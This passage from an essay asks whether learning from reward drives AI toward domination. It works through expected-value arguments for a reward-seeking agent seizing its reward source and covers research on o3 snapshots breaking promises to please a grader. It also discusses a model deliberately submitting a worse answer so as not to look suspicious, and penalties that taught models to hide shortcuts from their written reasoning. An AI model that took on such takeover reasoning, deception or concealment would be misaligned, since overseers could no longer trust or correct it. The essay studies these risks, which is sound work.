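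One of their examples is a loop of three situations, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other two moves. The average reward is 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, the three situations have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Most of each value is the same constant, 100. The agent has to learn that constant separately for every situation before it can see the small differences that matter for choosing. Subtracting the average reward from each reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Their order stays the same, so the subtraction doesn't make the agent want anything new.

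In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a refined method of subtracting the average reward raised the rate of reward on simulated robot tasks by about 9% to 158%, depending on the learning algorithm. Naik and colleagues point out that a program that subtracts nothing is in effect wrongly estimating the average as zero. In simple cases it still learns the right values, but more slowly. If subtracting the average made agents insatiable, leaving it out should change what they want as well as how fast they learn.

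### Restless animals and dissatisfied programs

The best evidence for Arel's view comes from animals. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes dopamine-releasing brain cells that fire more when a reward is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when it is as predicted. Each better-than-predicted reward raises the prediction, so the cells respond less to the same fruit juice next time, and only a better reward restores their response. When experimenters stimulate these cells directly, mice and monkeys repeat whatever brought the stimulation, which suggests that animals work for the signal as well as learn from it. Schultz thinks the mechanism draws animals towards the best rewards they can get, and that it may also cause "restlessness and greed".

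This is close to what Arel describes, but in Schultz's account the process stops when no better or worse rewards occur. The process also depends on the animal being attracted to the error signal itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning program uses the error only to adjust its estimates.

A designer might have a good reason to build in something more like the animal's restlessness. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated simple Q-learning agents whose reward could combine three parts: the ordinary reward, the reward minus what the agent had expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. Agents with the added comparisons learned faster and collected more of the ordinary reward, especially where rewards were rare or kept moving. Rewards that fell below the expected or aspiration level pushed these agents to try new actions.

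They were also less "happy", meaning the reward they experienced after the comparisons was lower. If the aspiration level was too high, they did worse at the task. They stayed dissatisfied without improving if the options were all much alike.

So a designer can add permanent dissatisfaction to a reward function or leave it out. Arel's machine might have it, since he wants to give it internal rewards for things like curiosity and surprise. But the problem would then come from that machine's particular rewards, while his argument was supposed to apply to reward learning in general. Dissatisfaction also led the agents in these simulations to explore, which does not by itself put them in conflict with anyone.

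### From wanting more to having an adversary

Suppose an agent runs the heating and watering in a greenhouse and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for the quality of the tomatoes. The gardener opens the vents too often, which keeps the reward at 0.90. Locking the gardener out would raise it to 0.95, so the gardener is what Arel calls a hurdle.

But the gardener also mends the pump. If the agent locks him out, the pump eventually breaks, the plants die and the reward falls to 0 for good. Under Arel's formula, with α at 0.1 and an expectation that starts at 0, keeping the gardener earns a total of 8.1 and locking him out earns almost nothing. If the agent has a robot arm that can mend the pump, locking him out earns 8.55 and becomes the better plan. If the agent could persuade him to leave the vents alone instead of locking him out, it would also earn 8.55, without conflict.

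The agent has the same objective in every version and always prefers more reward. Whether it treats the gardener as an adversary depends on what he contributes, what the agent can do without him, and what other plans are available. To conclude that an agent that always prefers more reward will treat people as adversaries, Arel needs the further premise that taking control from people would usually bring an AGI more reward than its alternatives. There is a serious case for such a premise, based on control as a means to other goals, but it doesn't follow from his equations. He comes closest when he says that an unconstrained agent will explore every means at its disposal to increase its rewards, but an agent can explore a plan and find that it wouldn't increase its reward.

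Even the agent with the robot arm has no drive to dominate. It wants better tomatoes, and if the gardener left, it would have no reason to find someone else to lock out.

Arel's prediction of mutual hostility is more plausible. People might try to shut down a harmless machine out of fear, and the machine might resist because it expected no reward once it was off. But that conflict would depend partly on how people behave, which Arel hopes to change by studying AGI closely as it develops and educating the public about it. He also suggests strict limits on a system's computing power and memory, though he doubts that anyone could work out exactly how much capacity is safe, or that every government would obey a ban. These doubts are good reasons to think that conflict would be hard to prevent, but if a limit on memory could prevent it, reward learning alone doesn't make it inevitable.

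### Could people reason with it?

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote a short reply, *Can't we just talk?*, published with Arel's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). He grants the mathematics for the sake of argument but objects to the word "inevitable". He points out that humans also try to maximise their wellbeing and have sometimes been a danger to humanity, but have found ways to reduce that danger. Rapaport thinks we should give some of those methods to AGIs.

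This is awkward for Arel, who relies on the comparison with people to make his insatiable agent believable. If people are insatiable in the same way and can still live together peacefully, then insatiability doesn't make conflict inevitable. Arel partly answers this by noting that even the most feared humans have the same physical limits as everyone else. A burglar has to sleep, can be in only one house at a time, and can't overpower a whole police force. Laws and prisons may work much less well on an agent without these limits.

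Rapaport also argues that anything with truly general intelligence must be able to use language and reason consciously. If it can understand us and we can understand it, he says, we can hope to negotiate and collaborate with it. He points out that this approach, unlike Arel's limits on memory, wouldn't require making the machine less capable. AI systems can now discuss almost anything in ordinary English. But they are neural networks, and Rapaport had contrasted the tacit reasoning of such networks with the explicit reasoning he thought necessary.

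Negotiation would help in some cases. If an AGI and a town both want water from the same river, the AGI might expect its reward to settle at 0.7 if it fights for all the water and at 0.8 if it shares. A common language would make it much easier for the two sides to discover this and agree on terms. But if the AGI expected 0.95 from fighting, the townspeople would have to offer something better or reduce the reward it could expect from fighting. Explaining how badly their children needed the water could leave the AGI's expected reward unchanged, even if it understood every word.

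A shared language therefore allows bargaining, but it doesn't create shared goals or ensure that a bargain lasts. An AGI that agreed to share while it was weak might stop once it was strong, unless somebody could still enforce the agreement or the AGI had come to care about the town.

### Is the trouble with reward maximisation or with intelligence?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a different reply to such fears in *Superintelligence* (2015). He complained that people take the dangers of a reward-maximising AI to be dangers of AI in general, when they are only problems with one way of building it. He was reviewing books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the point applies to Arel too.

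As an alternative, Goertzel recommends David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which intelligence develops through the interaction of many different parts with each other and their surroundings, and no fixed goal directs it. He thinks human intelligence is like this. Our goals shift constantly and explain only some of what we do, and children become interested in entirely new things as they grow up, instead of just getting better at pursuing the old ones. He expects the same of advanced AI, even if its programmers give it definite goals at the start. He also argues that an AI people build and teach is nothing like a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

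Goertzel's reply partly agrees with Arel. Arel's claim is about AGI that rests on reinforcement learning, and Goertzel wants people to build something else. If Goertzel is right, Arel's argument doesn't apply to intelligent systems that learn in other ways. Those systems still may not be safe, because an AI that invents its own goals might come to want to rule, or lose interest in people. Goertzel accepts that such development is unpredictable and comes with no guarantees, though he thinks building AIs to be cooperative would improve the odds. Developers have also kept using reinforcement learning, so Arel's question about reward-driven machines still matters in practice.

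### What the objective leaves out

Arel's objective has a problem that none of these replies removes. It contains only rewards and expectations, so any concern for people has to come from the reward. If two plans bring the greenhouse agent the same rewards, it has no reason to prefer one to the other, even if one leaves the gardener shut in a freezing shed all night. This is also true if the agent maximizes the discounted total or the average reward.

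The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes the hope behind reinforcement learning: if the agent gets reward only when it does what we want, it will learn to do what we want. In the greenhouse, the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every step the gardener is locked out. Locking him out gains the agent 0.05 a step, so a penalty of 0.02 wouldn't protect him, but a penalty of 0.10 would. The agent's constant preference for more reward, which worried Arel, would then give it a reason to keep the door open. This assumes that the penalty covers the harms that matter, that the agent can't tamper with whatever detects them, and that training produces an agent that pursues its reward.

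## What reward and punishment put into an agent's motives

An agent trained on reward won't necessarily pursue reward, because different motives can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. Those motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

### Three helpers with the same record

Suppose a company trains an AI to help a supervisor with office work. A camera records her face, and the AI receives a reward of 1 whenever software detects a smile and 0 otherwise. After months of training, the AI books her travel, checks her figures and often makes her smile.

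At least three motives could explain this record. The helper might want her work to go well, which is what the company intended. It might want her to smile, since smiles came with reward. Or it might want the reward itself, the number the software sends. An observer couldn't tell which motive it has on an ordinary day, but might be able to in an unusual situation.

| Situation | Wants her work to go well | Wants her to smile | Wants the reward |
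|---|---|---|---|
| Her report has a mistake, and hearing about it would only make her frown | Tells her | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| The software counts a poster of a grinning man as a smile | Ignores the poster | Ignores the poster | Points the camera at the poster |
| The camera is off for a week | Carries on working | Carries on trying to make her smile | Stops, or tries to turn the camera on |

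Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. A helper that told jokes all day and did no work would be an example. In a well-known case, a program had evolved to win at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It made moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default.

The company could try to fix its reward function by replacing the camera with an inspector who checks the work and rewards only useful help. But if useful help always made the supervisor smile during training, the helper could still come to want smiles. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting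 a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

None of the three helpers has a drive to dominate. The second and third could still treat the supervisor badly, because they care how she is doing only as a way to get something else.

### Turner's case that reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents probably won't be like the third helper. His argument was about policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of estimated values as Q-learning does.

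A small example shows how they work. Suppose the helper either checks the supervisor's figures or sits idle. It stores a number θ, and it checks the figures with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If the agent checks and receives a reward r, a simple version of the method adds r(1 − p) to θ, where p is the current probability of checking. When θ starts at 0, that probability is 50%. Three rewards of 1 for checking raise it to 62%, then 71%, then 76%. A punishment of −1 on the first try would have lowered it to 38%.

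The reward appears only in the rule that changes θ, not in the formula the helper uses to act. The helper can start checking figures more often without having any concept of reward. Turner describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", so on this view it is closer to a tool for shaping habits than to a prize.

He then asks what happens when a clever agent finds out where its reward comes from. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it away. The robot later works out that the button changes its habits, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and puts away less rubbish, which is a bad plan by its present goal. The father had the same reason for refusing the pill that would make him care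 only about stamps.

Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim in life. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things about equally.

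Textbook theorems prove that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, provided the agent tries everything often enough or can calculate as though it had. In Turner's example, an algorithm that met this condition would send you to the other side of the world to take cocaine, because the reward would be so large. Real learners don't try everything, and many would soon die if they did. The agent with two buttons could also miss the larger reward because it hadn't tried everything.

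Turner accepted that agents can come to want reward. If somebody eats a pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", the pleasure strengthens that thought along with the habit of eating pizza. Turner also accepted that a wide mix of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because they could help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes.

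Turner admitted in 2022 that he hadn't worked out what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, and he now thinks this was an important gap. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that chase it, before it receives any. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that puts the reward signal ahead of its task.

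### How power could become an end

If agents come to want things that accompanied reward, power could be one of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means.

Suppose a city trains an agent to keep its buses on time. The engineers know that controlling the traffic lights helps, so they give the agent 1 point of reward for each punctual bus and 0.1 for each minute it controls the lights. No buses run for eight hours at night. If the police asked for the lights during those hours, the agent would lose 48 points by handing them over, as many as it would lose by making 48 buses late. An agent that pursued this reward would try to keep control of the lights even when that didn't help the buses.

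The engineers only wanted punctual buses, but they have rewarded control as if it were valuable in itself. Turner's argument doesn't remove the danger, because training would strengthen the agent's habit of keeping control of the traffic lights even if the agent never came to want reward. If the engineers had rewarded the agent for the number of drivers who obeyed its orders, the result would look much like a drive to dominate.

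They could reward only punctual buses, but learning might then be slow, since a beginner would rarely get a bus anywhere on time. Taylor described the same difficulty in Minecraft. Engineers therefore have an ordinary reason to reward useful means, and control is often a useful means.

### Byrnes on ruthless planners

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, is much more pessimistic. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that we should expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a "ruthless sociopath", meaning an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

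Byrnes argues that an AI that could found a company and run it for years wouldn't be picking its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds ones that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. He calls the second consequentialism, and it is what reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do.

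He thinks the ruthlessness comes from the search. If a programmer specifies that the supervisor's happiness is good, a powerful planner would look for whatever makes her happiness most probable, which might be drugging her by force. Similarly, a rule against lying could become a rule against getting caught if only detected lies lower the score.

Byrnes says this argument doesn't need agents to be perfect maximisers, though it may seem to assume that they maximise their reward, which Turner denies. Ruthless people also make mistakes and have inconsistent wishes. He says that lacking any concern for people makes an agent ruthless, and an agent can lack that concern whatever else it wants. One that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

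Byrnes doubts that a helper could become kind by chance and then have its kindness reinforced. When the reward follows a smile, he expects the helper to end up wanting smiles, because the smile comes closer in time to the reward than kindness does, accompanies the reward more reliably, and is an easier concept to learn.

Turner and Byrnes could both be right about much of this. Turner's robot wants rubbish put away and doesn't care about its reward button. If a man is standing in front of the bin, that goal gives the robot no reason to be gentle with him. Whether it shoves him aside depends on what it would gain, just as locking out the gardener depended on who could mend the pump. Byrnes's argument therefore needs the premise, which he accepts, that very capable AIs would usually do better by getting rid of people or controlling them. That premise concerns control as a means to other goals.

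His evidence includes the experience of engineers who built planners and reward-trained agents before language models became the dominant approach. They often watched these systems exploit loopholes, which is good evidence that such systems don't follow intentions nobody wrote down. It is weaker evidence about how a broadly capable agent would treat people, because most of those systems ran in small simulated worlds with no people in them.

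Byrnes believes that human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, but that evolution gave us social instincts that keep most people from being ruthless. He thinks engineers could probably find something similar for machines, though nobody has yet. He concludes that reward-trained planners will be ruthless unless their reward function gives them real concern for others. This is a much weaker claim than saying that learning from reward must make an agent want to rule.

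### Are language models mostly imitators?

Byrnes largely exempts current language models from his argument. He thinks that they get nearly all their abilities from predicting human text, and that they aren't ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate aren't. In support, he cites several papers from 2025 that play down what reinforcement learning adds.

One reader replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers like these may soon be out of date. Højmark and colleagues report that the leading companies are still scaling it up "massively". Neither source gives a percentage for 2026, but a percentage wouldn't settle the matter, because a small amount of reward can change how an agent uses skills it already has. A courier who has driven for years may start speeding within a month of being paid by the parcel, even though the pay taught him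 hardly anything about driving.

Byrnes suspects that reinforcement learning, to the extent that it affects language models, pushes them towards ruthlessness. His larger doubt is whether imitation can lead to superintelligence at all. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without an outside teacher. To do the same, the models would have to generate new ideas and choose which to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to choose based on what achieves results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute what they had learned from human text.

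The same reader objected that people in the box would also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts would keep them from being ruthless. A good enough imitator might copy those instincts along with the inventiveness. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but is bad at imitating how Joe changes during the month. The disagreement is over how the models in the box would choose which ideas to keep. If they keep every idea that works and nothing else, concern for others will last only where it is useful, but it could last much longer if they judge ideas as decent people would.

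### An agent that wants the reward itself

The third helper, which wants the number from the camera software, has the most direct reason to take control away from people. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined agents that interfere with their own source of reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined the problem again in 2022.

Suppose honest work earns the helper an average reward of 0.9 a day, and controlling the camera would earn it 1 every day from then on. If it tries to take control of the camera and fails, the company switches it off and it earns no more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, honest work is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99), or 90, and a successful takeover is worth 100. The helper should try only if its chance of success is above 90%.

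Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each day that the company will switch it off even if it behaves. The value of honest work falls to

0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 45

A chance of success slightly above 45% is now enough, because the helper's present arrangement is less secure and it has less to lose. It is no greedier than before. If the discount factor were 0.5, the helper would care so little about the future that it would again need a chance of about 89%.

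After taking the camera, the helper would still have to protect it, because somebody might take it back. A helper that wants only reward has no other use for money, guards or computing power, so it might as well spend them on making the camera a little safer. It could end up controlling many people this way without caring about rank.

The argument needs all of these assumptions:

1. The agent wants the reward itself, and not the help or the smiles that used to produce it.
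2. It understands how the reward reaches it and can find a way to interfere.
3. It gives enough weight to later rewards.
4. Interfering would bring it more reward, or more secure reward, than honest work.
5. It has a good enough chance of succeeding before people can stop it.
6. It wants nothing else that outweighs the gain.

Turner rejects the first assumption for most trained agents but accepts it for AIXI, an idealised reward-maximiser. He writes that AIXI would kill you and feed itself reward forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. But he doesn't think real training produces anything like AIXI.

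The second assumption may not hold for a language model in daily use, because its developer may have stopped sending it rewards when training ended, leaving no reward signal to seize. Højmark and colleagues note that without a grader, the approval such a model sought is undefined. They think this makes its behaviour hard to predict, which doesn't make it safe.

Designers can also try to make the fourth assumption false. If honest work reliably earned the highest possible reward and the helper faced no risk of being switched off, it would gain nothing from a takeover. These conditions are easy to set in a mathematical model, but a real company can hardly promise never to switch off a faulty machine.

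In an experiment on tampering, Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, and ended with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under one in a hundred trials. Turner counts this in favour of his view, and it does suggest that a model doesn't learn to tamper by default, even when its training leads it in that direction.

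But an agent can want control of the reward button for other reasons. Quintin Pope, a researcher whose ideas influenced Turner's essay, says that an AI might seize the button so that nobody could use it to change what the AI values. Even the rubbish robot, which doesn't want reward, might do this to stay a robot that tidies up.

### Whose preferences does a trained model follow?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure how strongly language models are motivated by what their grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training. It normally rewards what the developers intended, so a model trying to do what the developers intended behaves like one trying to satisfy the grader. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly.

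Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and company style guides. For example, one copy read that the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders like double ones, and the other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code for ordinary tasks. If each copy used the marks it believed the grader liked, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leaders'.

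The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In an earlier version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents about a fictional European law on coding style. The model reasoned that the leaders would want the law obeyed, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might shift towards the grader's taste only because it was guessing what users wanted. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's taste in the instructions, since a clever model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

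They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. In the model trained to please graders, swapping the graders' and users' preferences changed how often the model used one coding style by 81 percentage points. The method worked less well on the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader's preferences on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to that model's training than to the measurement.

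They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and the fictional law. The model's behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

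Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the opposite. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
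|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model could be very honest, but mainly when it believed that honesty would raise its score. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. These results also bear on Byrnes's picture of language models as imitators. Both snapshots had learned from human text, but the later one had more reinforcement learning. Even if the extra training added little to the model's abilities, it seems to have greatly changed whose wishes the model acted on.

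Rewarding a model for cheating had a similar effect. The researchers tested two models from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, that had learned to alter the tests for their code instead of solving the problems. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points in one model, up from 33, and 15 points in the other, up from 2.

This evidence is limited because most of the tasks were short, the rise over training was seen in only one run, and the snapshots were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, but that would not easily explain why the late snapshot reacted much more strongly than the early one.

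The results also don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any tendency to act on beliefs about what will be rewarded. A model might please its grader as an end in itself or to avoid being retrained, and their test can't distinguish between these motives. The promise test also didn't involve the choice Turner had in mind, between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward, because the model that broke its promise also finished its task.

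Højmark and colleagues cite a report of related behaviour in another model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model reportedly gained access to a set of correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Managing what checkers will think is a worrying skill, but the model used it to get a good mark, not authority over anybody.

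### What punishment teaches

Punishment may not get rid of such behaviour. In a policy gradient method, punishing an action makes it less likely and, because the probabilities must add up to 1, makes the alternatives more likely. But the punishment contains no information about which alternative the trainer would prefer.

Suppose the helper checks accounts. It can do the work properly, take a shortcut and mention this in its notes, or take the same shortcut and keep quiet. At first the chances of these are 20%, 60% and 20%. A shortcut always passes the automatic check and earns 1, but mentioning it in the notes brings a penalty of 2, for a total of −1. After one such punishment, the simple method used earlier lowers the chance of a shortcut mentioned in the notes to about 45%, and raises the chances of proper work and of a silent shortcut equally, to about 27% each.

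Later rewards then determine whether the helper learns to do the work properly or take the silent shortcut. If proper work passes the check only half the time, it earns an average reward of 0.5, while the shortcut earns 1. The helper will learn to cheat quietly, even though every punishment it received was for something bad.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, discuss a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the notes would have thought the penalty was working.

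In the solutions, however, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

The run was small and not part of any product, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has also made this mistake, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained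 against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. CoT is short for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.

A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models that learned to cheat on their tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a commonly used penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. Those models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more in other ways, though across all the experiments this wider misbehaviour appeared in only some tests.

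Punishment can work well when it targets the harm itself. If an auditor checked the accounts and the helper's reward fell by 2 for every shortcut, whether or not the helper mentioned it, the helper's best policy would be to do the work properly. But it would also have a reason to learn which accounts the auditor never opens. Similarly, an agent whose developers punished it whenever they caught it trying to gain control over people might lose interest in control, or it might learn what they can catch.

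## Dominance and caregiving in animals and people

Animals also learn from reward and punishment, and many of them fight for rank. Humans, the most intelligent animals, have subdued most of the others. Some scientists argue that this doesn't show that intelligent learners generally want to dominate, because the pattern reflects our ancestry rather than intelligence.

### Why horns don't make an animal want to fight

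In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate. The wish to dominate has a separate origin. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals were better at gaining rank, and rank helped them have offspring, so intelligence and dominance became closely linked in our history. AI systems have no such history, and Zador and LeCun argue that they therefore never needed a survival instinct.

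The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that reasoning comes together with goals like beating rivals and accumulating resources in our species because natural selection is a competition, and that a machine could have the reasoning without those goals. He therefore rejects the argument that a machine more intelligent than us would treat us as humans have treated other animals, many of which we have domesticated or exterminated, and as technologically advanced societies have treated less advanced ones, which they have enslaved or destroyed.

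Horns are a good comparison for intelligence. A rabbit given horns wouldn't start challenging other rabbits, but horns do affect which fights are worth having. A stag that wants a mate and has a rival in the way gains more from fighting if he has antlers. Intelligence could similarly make domination useful to an agent that wants something else, a possibility LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have debated.

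So the argument counts against the claim that intelligence itself creates a drive to dominate, but Zador and LeCun go further and conclude that even in the worst case, robots will remain under our command. To support that conclusion, they would have to rule out the other ways a machine could acquire such a drive. A machine that did not evolve could still come to want control because of its reward function, as the bus agent might if its engineers rewarded it for controlling the traffic lights.

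Pinker also wrote that AI was nowhere near general intelligence and worked only where no abstract or step-by-step reasoning was needed. Those claims are badly outdated, but his point about motives doesn't depend on them, since he meant it to apply to superhumanly intelligent robots too.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun support their case with two other intelligent animals, elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, but the males sometimes fight over them.

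Elephants are better evidence than orangutans. Males and females of one species have similar brains and abilities, so intelligence can hardly explain why the males fight so much more. Female African savannah elephants do have ranks, which depend largely on age, but nobody thinks they are much more intelligent than Asian elephants, so intelligence can hardly explain this difference either. Orangutans spend most of their lives alone, so they have few chances to outrank others, even if they would want to in a group.

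Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence, but they give no measurements of either. Male and female elephants also differ in size, other hormones and what they stand to gain from winning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of testosterone.

Research on mice suggests that what a hormone does depends on which brain cells respond to it. One small region of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that helps control many instincts, is especially important for fights between males. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing this region abolishes natural attacks between males. When researchers switch it on with light, a mouse will attack females and even inanimate objects. The cells that seem to matter most have receptors for oestrogen and progesterone. Testosterone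 could still be involved, because the body can turn it into oestrogen. Cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus have the same oestrogen receptor, but they make mice look after pups.

Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". They give no figures for this either, and even if true, it would show little about whether intelligence makes people want power. Suppose five of the 100 adults in a village want to run it. If intelligence has nothing to do with wanting power, the smartest villager has a 5% chance of being one of the five. If being the smartest tripled that chance to 15%, the people seeking power would still rarely include the smartest villager.

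### Mice that work for a fight

Researchers can test whether an animal wants something by making the animal work for it. Golden, Heins and colleagues (*Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice*, 2017) taught older mice of the CD-1 strain to press a lever for the chance to attack a younger mouse of another strain.

*Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* describes such a test. The experimenters first put a stranger into each mouse's home cage for ten minutes on three days in a row, to see whether the mouse attacked. In the main task, each mouse had twelve two-minute trials a day. A light came on, and ten seconds later a lever slid out. If the mouse pressed it, the mouse got no food, but a tone sounded, a door opened and the experimenters guided in an intruder.

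The mice that Golden and colleagues trained were strongly motivated to press a lever for the chance to fight. They were also prone to start again after a period without fights, or after punishment had made them stop. About 19% of the mice in a large group showed behavior that the researchers compare to addiction. These mice attacked intensely, were less likely to choose a different reward over a fight, worked harder when a fight required more lever presses, and continued despite punishment.

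Some mice don't like fighting. Studies of this kind typically exclude 20% to 30% of mice because they don't attack in the first test. *Habenula as a Neural Substrate for Aggressive Behavior* reports an experiment in which aggressive mice came to prefer the chamber where they had met an opponent, while unaggressive mice came to avoid it, so the same kind of encounter was a reward for some mice and a punishment for others.

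These experiments show that hurting another animal can be rewarding in itself. It is less clear whether they show a drive to dominate. The mice may have wanted the fight rather than the rank that a win might bring. The researchers measured attacks and lever presses, but not how the mice treated an opponent that had already given in.

### Rats and mice that work for company

The same strain of mouse will also press a lever for friendlier contact. Lee, Venniro and colleagues (2024), in *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, gave eight males a lever that opened a door for 60 seconds. The door revealed a familiar cagemate behind wire mesh, which left little chance to fight. For five other males, the door opened onto an empty chamber.

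The researchers raised the number of presses needed for each opening from one to two, then four, then six. The mice with a cagemate pressed more to keep up their visits, and they got far more openings than the mice with an empty chamber. After about two weeks alone, they also pressed more in a test where no cagemate appeared. The groups were small, but the difference between them was large.

Lee and colleagues also let pairs of males meet without the mesh. Ten of the mice had lived alone for weeks and ten had lived in groups. The isolated mice attacked more, and the group-housed mice didn't attack their familiar partners at all. But isolation made no difference to how hard a mouse would work to see a cagemate through the mesh. The earlier experiments on fighting had mostly used isolated older males and smaller strangers, so a mouse's circumstances may strongly affect which reward it wants.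 We therefore can't tell whether a mouse wants company or a fight from its effort to reach another mouse alone.

*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews experiments in which female rats pressed a lever to get access to pups, sometimes more often than rats pressed for cocaine in the same set-up. More presses don't necessarily mean that rats prefer pups to cocaine, since a dose of cocaine takes time to wear off and a rat may pause before it wants another. Still, the pups were clearly a powerful reward. Jamieson and Kohl think they have to be, because looking after young takes a lot of energy and competes with eating, resting and staying safe.

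An attacker and a caregiver could therefore share a learning rule and differ only in what rewards them. In the two-button example, the estimate for the left button would have risen just as fast whether the reward came from licking a pup or from biting a stranger.

### Where care and attack part ways in the brain

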